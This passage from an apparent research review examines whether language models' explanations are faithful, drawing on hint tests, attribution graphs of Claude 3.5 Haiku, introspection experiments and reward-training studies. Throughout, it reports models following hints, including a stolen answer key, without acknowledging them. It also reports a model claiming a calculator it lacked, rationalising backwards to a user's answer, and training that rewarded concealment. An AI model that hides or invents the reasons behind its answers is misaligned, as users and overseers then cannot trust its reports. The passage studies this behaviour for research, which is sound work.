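| Metadata | A tag in the question gives C as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects C | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Stolen key | Someone accessed the answer key without permission, and it says C | 88.4% | 79.4% |

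The two classifiers differ most on the professor hint. In 883 of the 2,034 professor cases, the phrase search and panel counted the trace as acknowledging the hint and Claude did not. The reverse happened twice. The traces nearly always mentioned the professor, but by Claude's classification, almost half of them did not give the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

Dependence is the better standard for a self-explanation, because someone who reads that a professor favours C, followed by a page of physics that arrives at C, will probably think the physics decided the answer. But a judge that reads only the text can be wrong about dependence, and judges make mistakes even in spotting mentions. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found that their judge agreed with their own labels 80% of the time.

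Comparing rates from different studies is therefore risky. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study, but 74.8% or 94.8% in Young's, depending on the classifier. Young's hints were also more explicit than Anthropic's, and the model may have changed between the studies. Even within one study, rankings can depend on the classifier. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one classifier and seventh by the other.

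### Traces and visible answers

Most of these figures describe reasoning traces, which the user may never read. Young therefore searched the trace and the visible answer separately for mentions of the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted answer.

| Where the hint's keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
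| Neither | 11.8% |

The models differed widely in how often their answers mentioned the hint. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, mentioned it in 93.0% of its traces but in none of its answers. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it in 99.3% of its traces and 79.9% of its answers.

Much of the gap between what the models wrote in private and what they told the user can be explained without concealment. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and many of them gave only a letter. Young read just over 60 cases closely and found that this accounted for most of the omissions in the models with the largest gaps. A reply of "B" isn't an explanation, so GPT-OSS-120B's zero is little evidence of how it would explain itself if asked.

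The cases in which the model gave reasons are more revealing. On a question about diabetes and urinary infections, DeepSeek-R1's trace contained evidence for option B, but the hint pointed to D, which said that patients with diabetes were less likely to get mineral deposits on their catheters. Its answer justified D on the grounds that diabetes makes urine more dilute and so reduces the deposits, an argument that appeared nowhere in the trace. Young also found a GPT-OSS-120B trace that included a plan not to say outright that D was false. The stated reason was to avoid confusion, so even this apparently deliberate omission need not have been an attempt to hide the hint. Young does not report how common either kind of case was.

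Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, avoided the problem of one-letter answers by collecting an explanation with each answer. They gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without hints, the models got between 86% and 92% right. When the researchers added a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", ChatGPT chose that answer 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of these trials, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did.

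The software that checked for mentions could have missed subtle ones. Claude's 51% also covers every trial with a wrong hint, so it may include some in which Claude mentioned the hint and rejected it. Still, one-letter answers can't explain why the other two models almost never mentioned the hints. Claude mentioned the hints more often, but was also swayed by them.

Afolabi and colleagues also tried a version of Turpin's trick, in which the correct answer to every example was B. It hardly worked, as the models chose B at most 2% of the time when it was wrong. None of their explanations mentioned the position of the answers, but position had almost no influence, so we can't judge from this whether the explanations were faithful.

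### Asking about the hint directly

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested whether models acknowledge a hint when asked about it, in a study of 11 models and over 9,000 trials. Each question in the main experiment contained a hint towards a wrong answer. When asked only to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 replies. Mehta then asked them whether they had noticed any hints, suggested answers or metadata, and whether these had influenced their reasoning. In 99.4% of cases, they said they had noticed the hint. Mehta concludes that the models see the hints and choose not to report them.

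In many cases, the models didn't mention the hint because they hadn't used it. Across Mehta's main experiment, they followed the hint only 22% of the time. The 20.7% covers all the trials, including those in which the model ignored the hint, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 25%, which counts only hints that worked. In one example, a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified meaning of GDP. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the correct answer without mentioning the tag, and when asked, it said it had seen the tag but knew what GDP stood for. The tag hadn't caused the answer, so a faithful explanation could leave it out.

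The cases that matter are the 382 in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it, but Mehta's figures for them conflict. Mehta classifies 317 as denials in the follow-up and 65 as admissions. But if almost every model confirmed noticing the hint, there should have been only about 33 denials in all the trials with a follow-up question. The figures would be consistent if most of the 317 replies acknowledged the hint but denied that it had influenced the answer. In that case, asking directly revealed the influence in only 17% of the 382 cases.

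A "yes" to the question about noticing is weak evidence. The hint was still in the conversation, so the model could find it by rereading, as could an outsider. Mehta acknowledges that the wording also encouraged a "yes". Mehta didn't run a control that put the same question to models that had seen no hint.

Mehta did run a control for a different prompt, which told the models before they answered to check for hints and state any they found. With this instruction, they mentioned the hint in every trial of the main experiment. But they also reported hints in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none. Suppose half of a set of questions contain hints and a model reports all of them. If it also reports hints in 68.2% of the others, then only 59% of its reports are true:

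$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.682} \approx 0.59$$

The 68.2% may be too high, because Mehta's software searched for words such as "hint" and "metadata" and could have counted a reply that said there were no hints. The follow-up question may also have a different error rate, because it was worded differently and came after the answer. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a model's "yes" as a reliable admission. The instruction also changed the decisions it was meant to reveal. In a separate experiment, it raised the share of hints the models followed from 29.5% to 53.2%, and their accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%.

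So relevance can explain why models don't mention hints they ignored. When they followed a hint, we can't tell from Mehta's data whether they concealed its influence or didn't recognise it. They could also have been agreeing with a leading question when they later admitted it.

Hao and colleagues inserted into models' traces a reason for leaving an item off a list, then asked open questions such as "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" These questions don't hint at the planted reason, so a model can't give it just by agreeing. When the reason sounded sensible, for instance that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name, the three models disclosed it in 14.2%, 35.3% and 70.9% of cases. When the reason was hatred of humans, they disclosed it in 1.0%, 5.1% and 17.9% of cases.

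### Influences that are already in the question

Few people tell a chatbot that a professor favours option C, so hint tests may not represent ordinary use. *Walk the Talk?*, by Katie Matton and colleagues, looks for influences that are already in the question, such as the applicants' genders in the nursing example. A second model lists the concepts in a question, then rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The researchers collect 50 responses to each version and measure how far the answers move:

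$$\text{effect of a concept} = \text{average over rewrites } x' \text{ of } D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\text{answer} \mid x')\ \|\ P(\text{answer} \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original question, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, which is zero if the rewrite doesn't change them. The researchers also measure how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. The faithfulness score is the correlation across concepts between this frequency and the size of the effect, so a model scores well if it cites the concepts with large effects and leaves out those with small ones.

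One of their tests used questions that Turpin and colleagues had designed to elicit biased choices from models. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven, and the model is asked who is generally incompetent. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly always replied that they couldn't tell. The two GPT models explained that the behaviour was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help.

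The behaviour was equally ambiguous in both versions, so ambiguity alone can't explain why the models declined to choose in only one. Matton and colleagues suspect the cause is safety training, which teaches models to avoid judgments that might draw on stereotypes. Many people would approve of that influence, but the explanation still leaves it out. Of the three concepts in the question, wealth had by far the largest effect on GPT-4o's answers. GPT-4o never mentioned wealth in its explanations, though it always mentioned the men's tasks, which had almost no effect.

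| Model | Score on social bias questions | Score on medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

With only 30 questions in each set, these scores are too uncertain to rank the models. GPT-4o's score on social bias could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.86. A single score can also miss what matters most to a user. GPT-3.5 had the highest score on the social bias questions, but its explanations left out the influence of social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o's explanations more often left out the influence of its safety training. All three models are now old, but the method works without a planted hint, and it found the same kind of omission that hint tests do.

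### Could it be reasonable to leave out the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava object that hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one, since leaving out the hint doesn't make the rest of the explanation false. For example, a hint might lead a model to write an argument for C, which might then lead it to answer C. The argument is then one of the causes of the answer, and an explanation that gives only the argument is incomplete. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises another possibility, that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, so there might be no single step at which the model used it.

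To test their objection, Zaman and Srivastava took traces in which three small models had followed a hint without mentioning it, and replaced each trace with three dots. In many of their settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the traces had contributed to those answers. But this doesn't show that the traces would give a reader the right idea of how the model behaves. For example, someone who sees only the argument for C will expect the model to answer C again, even though it would answer A without the hint.

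Zaman and Srivastava also generated many traces for each question, on the theory that a hint left out of one for brevity should turn up in another. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it reached nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B, though it stayed below 50% for the other two models. For hints in metadata or visual marks, extra traces barely helped. Even the 90% is less impressive than it sounds. If each trace had the same independent chance $p$ of mentioning the hint, then

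$$1 - (1-p)^{16} = 0.9 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.13.$$

So the result shows that Gemma could mention the professor, but an asker who reads one explanation would usually not hear about it.

A different defence is that the asker already knows about the hint, because in most of these tests it is in the question. On Miller's account, an explainer can leave out what the asker knows. This would excuse a model for not repeating that a professor favours C. It is a weaker excuse for not saying that the professor's opinion decided the answer, because the asker can't learn that from the question. The defence fails if someone other than the asker reads the explanation, such as a patient reading advice based on a doctor's notes.

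If models left out hints because they judged them unimportant to the asker, they should more often acknowledge the hints that people would obviously want to know about. The traces give this some support. Claude judged that the models Young tested acknowledged depending on a stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, compared with 53.9% for a professor's opinion and 35.5% for their own supposed earlier answer. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. But training that encourages models to point out wrongdoing could produce the same pattern, and the models still didn't acknowledge depending on the stolen key for about a fifth of the answers they took from it.

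The visible answers seem to show the opposite. Young found that models mentioned the professor in both trace and answer in 58.8% of cases, whereas in 62.7% of the stolen-key cases they mentioned the hint only in the trace. The two groups of cases come from different mixes of models, so this difference may not mean that models hide what looks bad. GPT-OSS-120B, Step-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which rarely mentioned any hint in their answers, supplied 29% of the stolen-key cases but only 14% of the professor cases. Each of them left both hints out of the answer more than 90% of the time.

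The Einstein lists are a better test because the usual excuses for leaving out a cause don't apply. The question names the foil, a list with Einstein on it, and the planted reason is what kept him off. That reason was in the trace, not in anything the asker had written. Anyone would want to know that a model had left someone out because it hated humans, yet this was the reason the models were least likely to give. A small comparison by Hao and colleagues suggests that models don't simply treat such a bizarre sentence as a glitch. Models attributed the instruction to the user when it was in the user's prompt, but adopted it as their own decision when it was in the trace.

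## Comparisons of explanations with activity inside the model

If a model adds correctly, testing it with new numbers or planted hints won't show whether it carries the one or adds in some other way. To check its explanation of its method, researchers have to examine the model's internal steps between the question and the answer.

### How researchers trace a computation

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced some of these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. A single neuron typically has several unrelated functions, which makes the steps hard to read directly from the neurons. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate parts of Haiku using 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at any time. A feature often responds to something people can recognise, such as Texas or a sum that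 ends in 5. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how much each active feature strengthened or weakened later features and the final answer. They dropped the weak connections, grouped features with similar meanings and drew the remaining connections as a diagram called an attribution graph. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph ran from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

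The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers changed the features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, Haiku answered Sacramento.

The method leaves out a lot. The imitation doesn't reproduce Haiku exactly, and whatever it misses goes into the graph as errors that nobody can interpret. The method also doesn't explain the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words each new word draws on. For example, when the model was asked a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph showed that it answered B because it had already marked B as correct, but not how it had worked out that 1945 was right. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later developed a way to add attention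 to the graphs.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. A graph showing that the model did something other than what it described is good evidence against the description, particularly if changing the step it shows changes the answer. The absence of a step the model mentioned is weaker evidence, because the method could have overlooked it.

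### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

The researchers asked Haiku for the sum in one word, so it couldn't write out any working. The graph showed two routes running in parallel. One combined features for numbers of roughly the right size to get a sum near 92. The other used a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table to get a sum ending in 5 from a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. The two routes then combined to give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

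The addition-table feature also turned up in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped Haiku predict the publication year, 1995, by adding 36 to the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers swapped it for the feature that adds 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature supplies the last digit.

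The researchers then asked, "Briefly, how did you get that?" Haiku replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to get 9. When the researchers traced the 95 within this longer conversation, they found the same features as before, so Haiku had not switched to the schoolbook method. Its reply was right that the sum of 6 and 9 mattered, but the graph shows a rough estimate of the whole total instead of a carried 1 and a sum of the tens.

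Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add because training adjusted the network until its predictions improved. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, makes the same suggestion. This account is plausible, but the published graph traces where the 95 came from and doesn't trace the words of the explanation.

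### Is the reply a fabrication?

Haiku might have taken the question as a request to show its working, as a pupil would if a teacher asked "How did you get that?" Most teachers would accept its reply, which is also a good justification because anyone can use it to check that 95 is right. But the question was about how Haiku got the answer, and Haiku replied in the first person and the past tense. A fairer test would ask what happened inside the network, as opposed to how people do such sums. If Haiku still described carrying, its reply could not be defended as an answer to a different question.

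The reply might also be an explanation at another level. Miller reviews several ways of dividing explanations into levels and advises designers to adopt one, because the right answer to a why-question depends on the level at which someone asks it. One of these schemes, from the vision scientist David Marr, distinguishes what a system computes, the procedure it uses and the hardware that carries it out.

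| Level | An accurate explanation of the 95 |
|---|---|
| What the system computes | It added the two numbers |
| Procedure | It estimated the total and found the last digit separately |
| Hardware | Computer chips multiplied and added long lists of numbers |

The explanation about carrying the one and the account of the two routes both make claims about procedure. They are therefore rival explanations at the same level, so this defence fails. "I added the two numbers" would have been true, though not very informative.

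Explanations can be given at different levels, so a faithful one need not describe the network's features or neurons. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, cites Miller's observation that people rarely explain human behaviour in terms of low-level psychology or neurology. Haiku could have given a faithful explanation in ordinary language by saying that it estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately.

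The claim about carrying is therefore probably a fabrication. Selection can't explain it, because selection only leaves causes out. Haiku seems to have had to guess its method, and to have based the guess on how people usually add. There is no sign in the exchange that it had access to the true method and chose to hide it.

### When the explanation matches

Haiku's explanations are sometimes consistent with the graphs. In one medical example, a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure, a headache and severe pain in her upper abdomen. Haiku suggested asking whether she had visual disturbances, and explained that her symptoms strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt hadn't mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it were active before Haiku answered. When the researchers suppressed them, Haiku suggested asking about decreased appetite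 instead.

So preeclampsia was a real cause of the suggestion, and Haiku's explanation was faithful in that respect. But the explanation is poor evidence that Haiku had access to its own steps. Medical textbooks connect those symptoms with preeclampsia, so a model that explained itself from general knowledge would have said the same. The addition case is a better test because Haiku's method differs from the one in textbooks.

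Reasoning traces can also be faithful or unfaithful. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Haiku's trace used the square root of 64, and the graph showed that Haiku had computed this. Another problem required five times the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku cannot work out directly. One trace included a claim that Haiku had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, which suggests that Haiku was guessing.

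In another version, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku's trace gave the cosine as 0.8, as though Haiku had calculated it. The graph showed that Haiku had worked backwards to get 0.8, dividing the user's 4 by the 5 that the cosine would be multiplied by in the next step. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the trace changed to arrive at the new one. A hint test could have shown that the user's suggestion mattered, but the graph also showed which step of the trace had been made to fit it.

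### Sarkar's argument that models cannot explain themselves

Sarkar argues that we should expect any language model to give false accounts of how it reached an answer, as Haiku did with its addition. When a user asks a model to explain an answer, the model generates the explanation by running the same kind of text prediction again. A real explanation of the mechanism would refer to the training data, parameters or network activity that produced the answer. If the model cannot access that information while writing, its explanation cannot reflect it. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it is supposed to explain.

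Sarkar argues that asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may change the answer, perhaps for the better, but the explanation still has no connection to the mechanism that produced the answer. Sarkar considers even "post-hoc rationalisation" too generous a term, because rationalising implies some self-reflection.

The conclusion follows if models have no access at all, but text prediction doesn't rule out access. People also use the same brain to produce their answers and their explanations. Sarkar is right that a transformer has no record of its training data to consult. But it can draw on hidden representations from earlier in the conversation, which may contain intermediate results such as "the sum is near 92". Experiments are needed to test whether a model can put such results into words.

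### Inserting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by changing a model's internal activity and asking the model about it. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey, who also worked on the addition study, recorded the activity produced by "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation:

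$$v_{\text{dust}} = h(\text{dust}) - \overline{h(\text{other words})}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, v_{\text{dust}}$$

Here $h$ is the activity at one layer and $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection. In the prompt, researchers told the model that they might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to say yes, identify the concept, and report the injection before using the word. Otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own writing about dust.

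Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply making it agreeable. In some failed trials, the injected concept affected the reply, but the model didn't recognise it. After an injection of "ocean", Opus said it detected nothing, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

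These results make a yes much more informative than a no. Suppose half of a set of trials include an injection, and a model catches a fifth of them with no false alarms. Every yes is then correct, but the share of its noes that are correct is only

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.56.$$

The same may be true of explanations. A model's denial that an applicant's postcode affected its decision may be very little evidence about whether it did, even if the denial is not deceptive.

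Opus also did much worse without a description of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 replies suggested that Opus had recognised the concept. Someone asking for an ordinary explanation would not usually tell the model what kind of internal influence to look for.

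In another experiment, closer to an ordinary request for an explanation, Lindsey put the word "bread" into Opus's reply, where it didn't belong, and then asked about it. Opus said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into Opus's activity before that reply, Opus accepted the word as intentional. Opus apparently judged whether it had meant to say the word by checking its earlier internal activity. Most people in the choice blindness experiments failed a comparable test.

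This is direct evidence against Sarkar's premise, although it concerns a single word. It doesn't show that Opus could explain how it added two numbers or weighed a patient's symptoms. Lindsey stresses that the models still usually fail, and that they may invent the rest of what they say about an injected thought, such as how it felt.

Later work supports both the detection result and the warning. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the detection of injected thoughts in large open-source models. These models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple", and came sooner than their correct ones. A self-report can therefore begin with a real observation and continue with a fabrication, and the person asking may not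 be able to tell which part is which.

The ability seems to depend on the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Lindsey found that models without this training detected injected concepts no more often than they raised false alarms, which suggests that imitating human text is not enough. Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that detection was strongest when the model was playing its trained assistant role. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) shows that researchers can also train the ability directly. After training, a small DeepSeek model could name injected concepts it had not been trained on.

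### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

A model could also describe itself accurately by learning about its own behaviour from the outside, as another model could. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues introduced the now-standard test for this. They trained one model on data about its own behaviour and a second model on the same data. If the first model then predicts its own behaviour better than the second model predicts it, the first may have information that isn't in the data. They found such an advantage on simple tasks.

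Later results conflict. *Would this change your answer?* trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour, then applied the test to them. Each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites another negative result, in which Song and colleagues found that models guessed their own sampling temperature no better than other models'. Temperature controls how randomly software picks each token. But the software applies it after the network has calculated the probabilities, so this result is weak evidence about whether models have access to the network's own steps.

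Li and colleagues did find an advantage, and tested knowledge of internal activity as well as behaviour. They trained several models to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B, such as one that responds to the names of cities. The explainer received the feature's pattern of activity directly, as if it were a word in the prompt. A judge compared the explainer's description with an existing label for the feature. The researchers also gave the explainers whole patterns of activity in place of single features, and tested how well the resulting descriptions predicted activity.

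| Model describing Llama 3.1 8B | Match with existing labels (0–100) | Prediction of activity (correlation × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a pre-trained connection | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with a connection that started out random | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

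Llama 3.1 8B described itself better than Qwen or the much larger Llama did, but no better than its predecessor did. The larger Llama improved greatly after the researchers trained a connection to translate the smaller model's activity into the larger model's format. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from similar internal representations. This similarity may also explain the small predictive advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for models' own explanations, since the explanations they used for comparison came from other model families.

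Li and colleagues also found an advantage in predicting what would happen if someone replaced part of the model's internal activity, and in predicting how the answer would change without a hint. The hint result conflicts with the findings of *Would this change your answer?* and, according to that paper, with those of Binder and colleagues in a similar setting. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is not strictly self-explanation, because the trained model describes the model as it was before training.

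Even so, their results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models cannot explain themselves, since a model can learn to translate its own internal activity into words. But in the feature experiment, the researchers chose the activity and gave it to the model, whereas a model answering "why?" has to find the relevant activity itself. If a model solves a problem without a reasoning trace, it also has no written working to consult when it explains its answer, so a faithful account of its steps depends even more on finding that activity.

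## Training experiments: rewarding approval and rewarding faithfulness

A model that could find the causes of its answer might still not report them, because its training may have rewarded a different explanation. Researchers can test this by changing the reward and seeing how the explanations change.

### What the scorer sees

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it on people's preferences. People compare responses, and a separate network called a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The reward model then scores new responses from the language model, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

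If $x$ is the prompt, $e$ the explanation and $y$ the answer, the score is

$$r = R(x, e, y).$$

This formula leaves out the hidden representations that led to the answer. Suppose one lending model refuses Ana a loan because of her debts and another because of her postcode, but both write "because of your debts". They get the same score, though only the first explanation is true. The second model would probably score lower if it cited her postcode, because people dislike that reason, so training would push it towards citing her debts. A human judge who reads only the response can't tell which explanation is true either.

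### Rewards that lead a model to hide what it used

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, set up two tests in which the prompt contained information that could raise the model's score, along with an instruction not to use it.

In the first test, Math Book, Llama 3.1 8B answered multiple-choice algebra problems. The prompt included a "math book" containing the question itself and two other problems, with solutions to the question and one of the others. In the second, BiasQA, the model chose a male or female pronoun to complete a sentence, such as one about a client who had heard good things about a toolmaker's service. It was instructed not to rely on stereotypes about professions. In both tests, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and the reward model scored the whole response.

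The researchers tested whether the model had used the forbidden information by replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". Even before further training, the model relied on both the solution and the profession. In Math Book, its accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher when it had the solution, but the share of responses that admitted using the solution differed by only 1.6 points.

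The reward model favoured this concealment by scoring correct answers higher when the reasoning didn't mention the solution, since the prompt had forbidden using it.

Ferreira and colleagues first applied the reward without any training. The language model wrote 16 responses, and the reward model picked the best. In Math Book, this raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while admissions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Picking the best of 16 responses also helps without the solution, and the advantage from having the solution narrowed from 18.8 to 15.0 points, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that the model relied on the solution more. The evidence is clearer in BiasQA, where the effect of the profession on stereotyped answers grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, but admissions rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

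They then trained the model to favour the highest-scoring of ten responses over the lowest-scoring one. They also tried giving the reward model the information it lacked. They ran each prompt again without the forbidden information. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response saying that the model had used that information. In a stricter version, they added the sentence only if the model had given the correct or stereotyped answer with the information but not without it.

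The table shows how often the model gave the correct or stereotyped answer only when it had the forbidden information, and did not admit using it. The figures are based on the majority answer from 16 responses.

| Test and reward model | Before training | Ordinary reward | Admission added | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math Book, smaller reward model | 27.2% | 34.0% | 33.6% | 31.6% |
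| Math Book, larger reward model | 27.2% | 33.9% | 35.2% | 32.5% |
| BiasQA, smaller reward model | 14.1% | 9.8% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| BiasQA, larger reward model | 14.1% | 25.0% | 7.5% | 11.7% |

Ordinary reward made explanations less faithful in three of the four rows and more faithful in the other, so the effect depends on the reward model. The effect also depends on how the researchers sample the answers. When the model always picked its most probable next token, the Math Book figure rose only from 24.8% to 25.7% or 27.2%.

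The added admissions helped a great deal in BiasQA and little in Math Book. The researchers added the sentence whether or not the model had already admitted using the information, so an honest response could lose points too. This encouraged the model to stop using the information, not just to admit using it, and in BiasQA the profession came to affect its responses less. The explanations became more faithful partly because the model's behaviour changed to match them.

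### Explanations that follow the user

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that sycophancy often increases during preference training, of which RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is a common form. That paper is about answers, and there is less evidence about explanations. Some of the hints in Mehta's experiments appealed to the wish to please the user. Models followed these hints 45.5% of the time, more than any other type, and acknowledged them 43.6% of the time. Their explanations therefore often left out the user's influence, but Mehta didn't vary the training, so the result can't show that rewarding approval caused the omissions.

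*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that a model's account of its own state can also follow what the context suggests. When a tool's description implied that using it would bring relief, models reported less aversion, although the state of the task had not changed. The paper treats this as a form of sycophancy, but it could equally be imitation, since people in stories usually feel better after receiving relief.

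### Rewarding a mention only when the factor mattered

Training can also reward explanations for describing the model's decision faithfully, without trying to change the decision. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, did this by inserting a word or phrase into a question and checking whether the answer changed. In their example, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When "secretly" is inserted, the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention "secretly", but should leave it out if inserting the word had not changed the answer.

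Let $I$ be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 if it didn't, and let $M$ be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M = I \\ 0 & \text{if } M \neq I. \end{cases}$$

This is close to Lipton's Difference Condition, because the word belongs in the explanation only if it made the difference between the two answers. The model writes the explanation after its answer, so the method trains self-explanations rather than reasoning traces.

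Cheah and colleagues measured success by the correlation between $I$ and $M$ across a whole dataset, a measure called Phi-CCT. Suppose they test 200 insertions, half of which changed the answer:

| | Explanation mentions it | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion changed the answer | 80 (reward 1) | 20 (reward 0) |
| Insertion didn't change the answer | 20 (reward 0) | 80 (reward 1) |

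The correlation is the product of the two rewarded cells minus the product of the other two, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

$$\phi = \frac{80 \times 80 - 20 \times 20}{\sqrt{100 \times 100 \times 100 \times 100}} = 0.6$$

A model that mentioned every insertion would still receive the reward half the time, but readers could not tell from its explanations which insertions mattered, and Cheah and colleagues would score it zero. Ordinary hint tests cover only the top row, so the model would get a perfect score on them.

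The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on questions about everyday social situations and about whether one sentence follows from another. The insertions were either random words or opinions, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A. With random words, training raised the correlation to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. With opinions, the correlation reached 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen, and as much as 0.691 on types of questions not in the training data.

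The scores for opinions are somewhat uncertain because Cheah and colleagues report the same three numbers for a different kind of training, in which the models learned only to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. One set is probably a copying error. The 0.691 more likely belongs to the rewarded explanations, since they describe the yes-or-no training as transferring only modestly to new questions.

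On random words, the yes-or-no training raised the correlation between the models' predictions and the true effects from about zero to 0.537 for Llama and from 0.110 to 0.552 for Qwen. But when the researchers asked these models to explain their answers, the models usually gave generic explanations, such as that the word had not affected the decision. The training taught them to recognise an influence when asked about it, but not to mention it unprompted.

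Another weakness is that the researchers worked out which insertions mattered before training and never updated the list. Training the explanations could also change the model's decisions, so some of the gain may have come from decisions changing to match the old list. The explanations became shorter, particularly when they didn't mention the insertion. They did not copy more of the prompt, which would have been an easy way to include the inserted word by chance.

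### From naming a word to editing a sentence

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tested whether a model that learns to name influential words also gets better at other kinds of explanation. They used three styles of explanation, in which the model named the most important word in a text, blanked it out, or changed it so that its own classification would flip.

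To create training examples, they hid each word in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer fell:

$$\text{influence}(w) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \text{ with } w \text{ hidden})$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer to text $x$. If the model called "I hate waking up early" negative and hiding "hate" had the largest effect, the training example taught the model to name "hate". An explanation counted as faithful if removing or changing the word as the explanation indicated flipped the model's answer.

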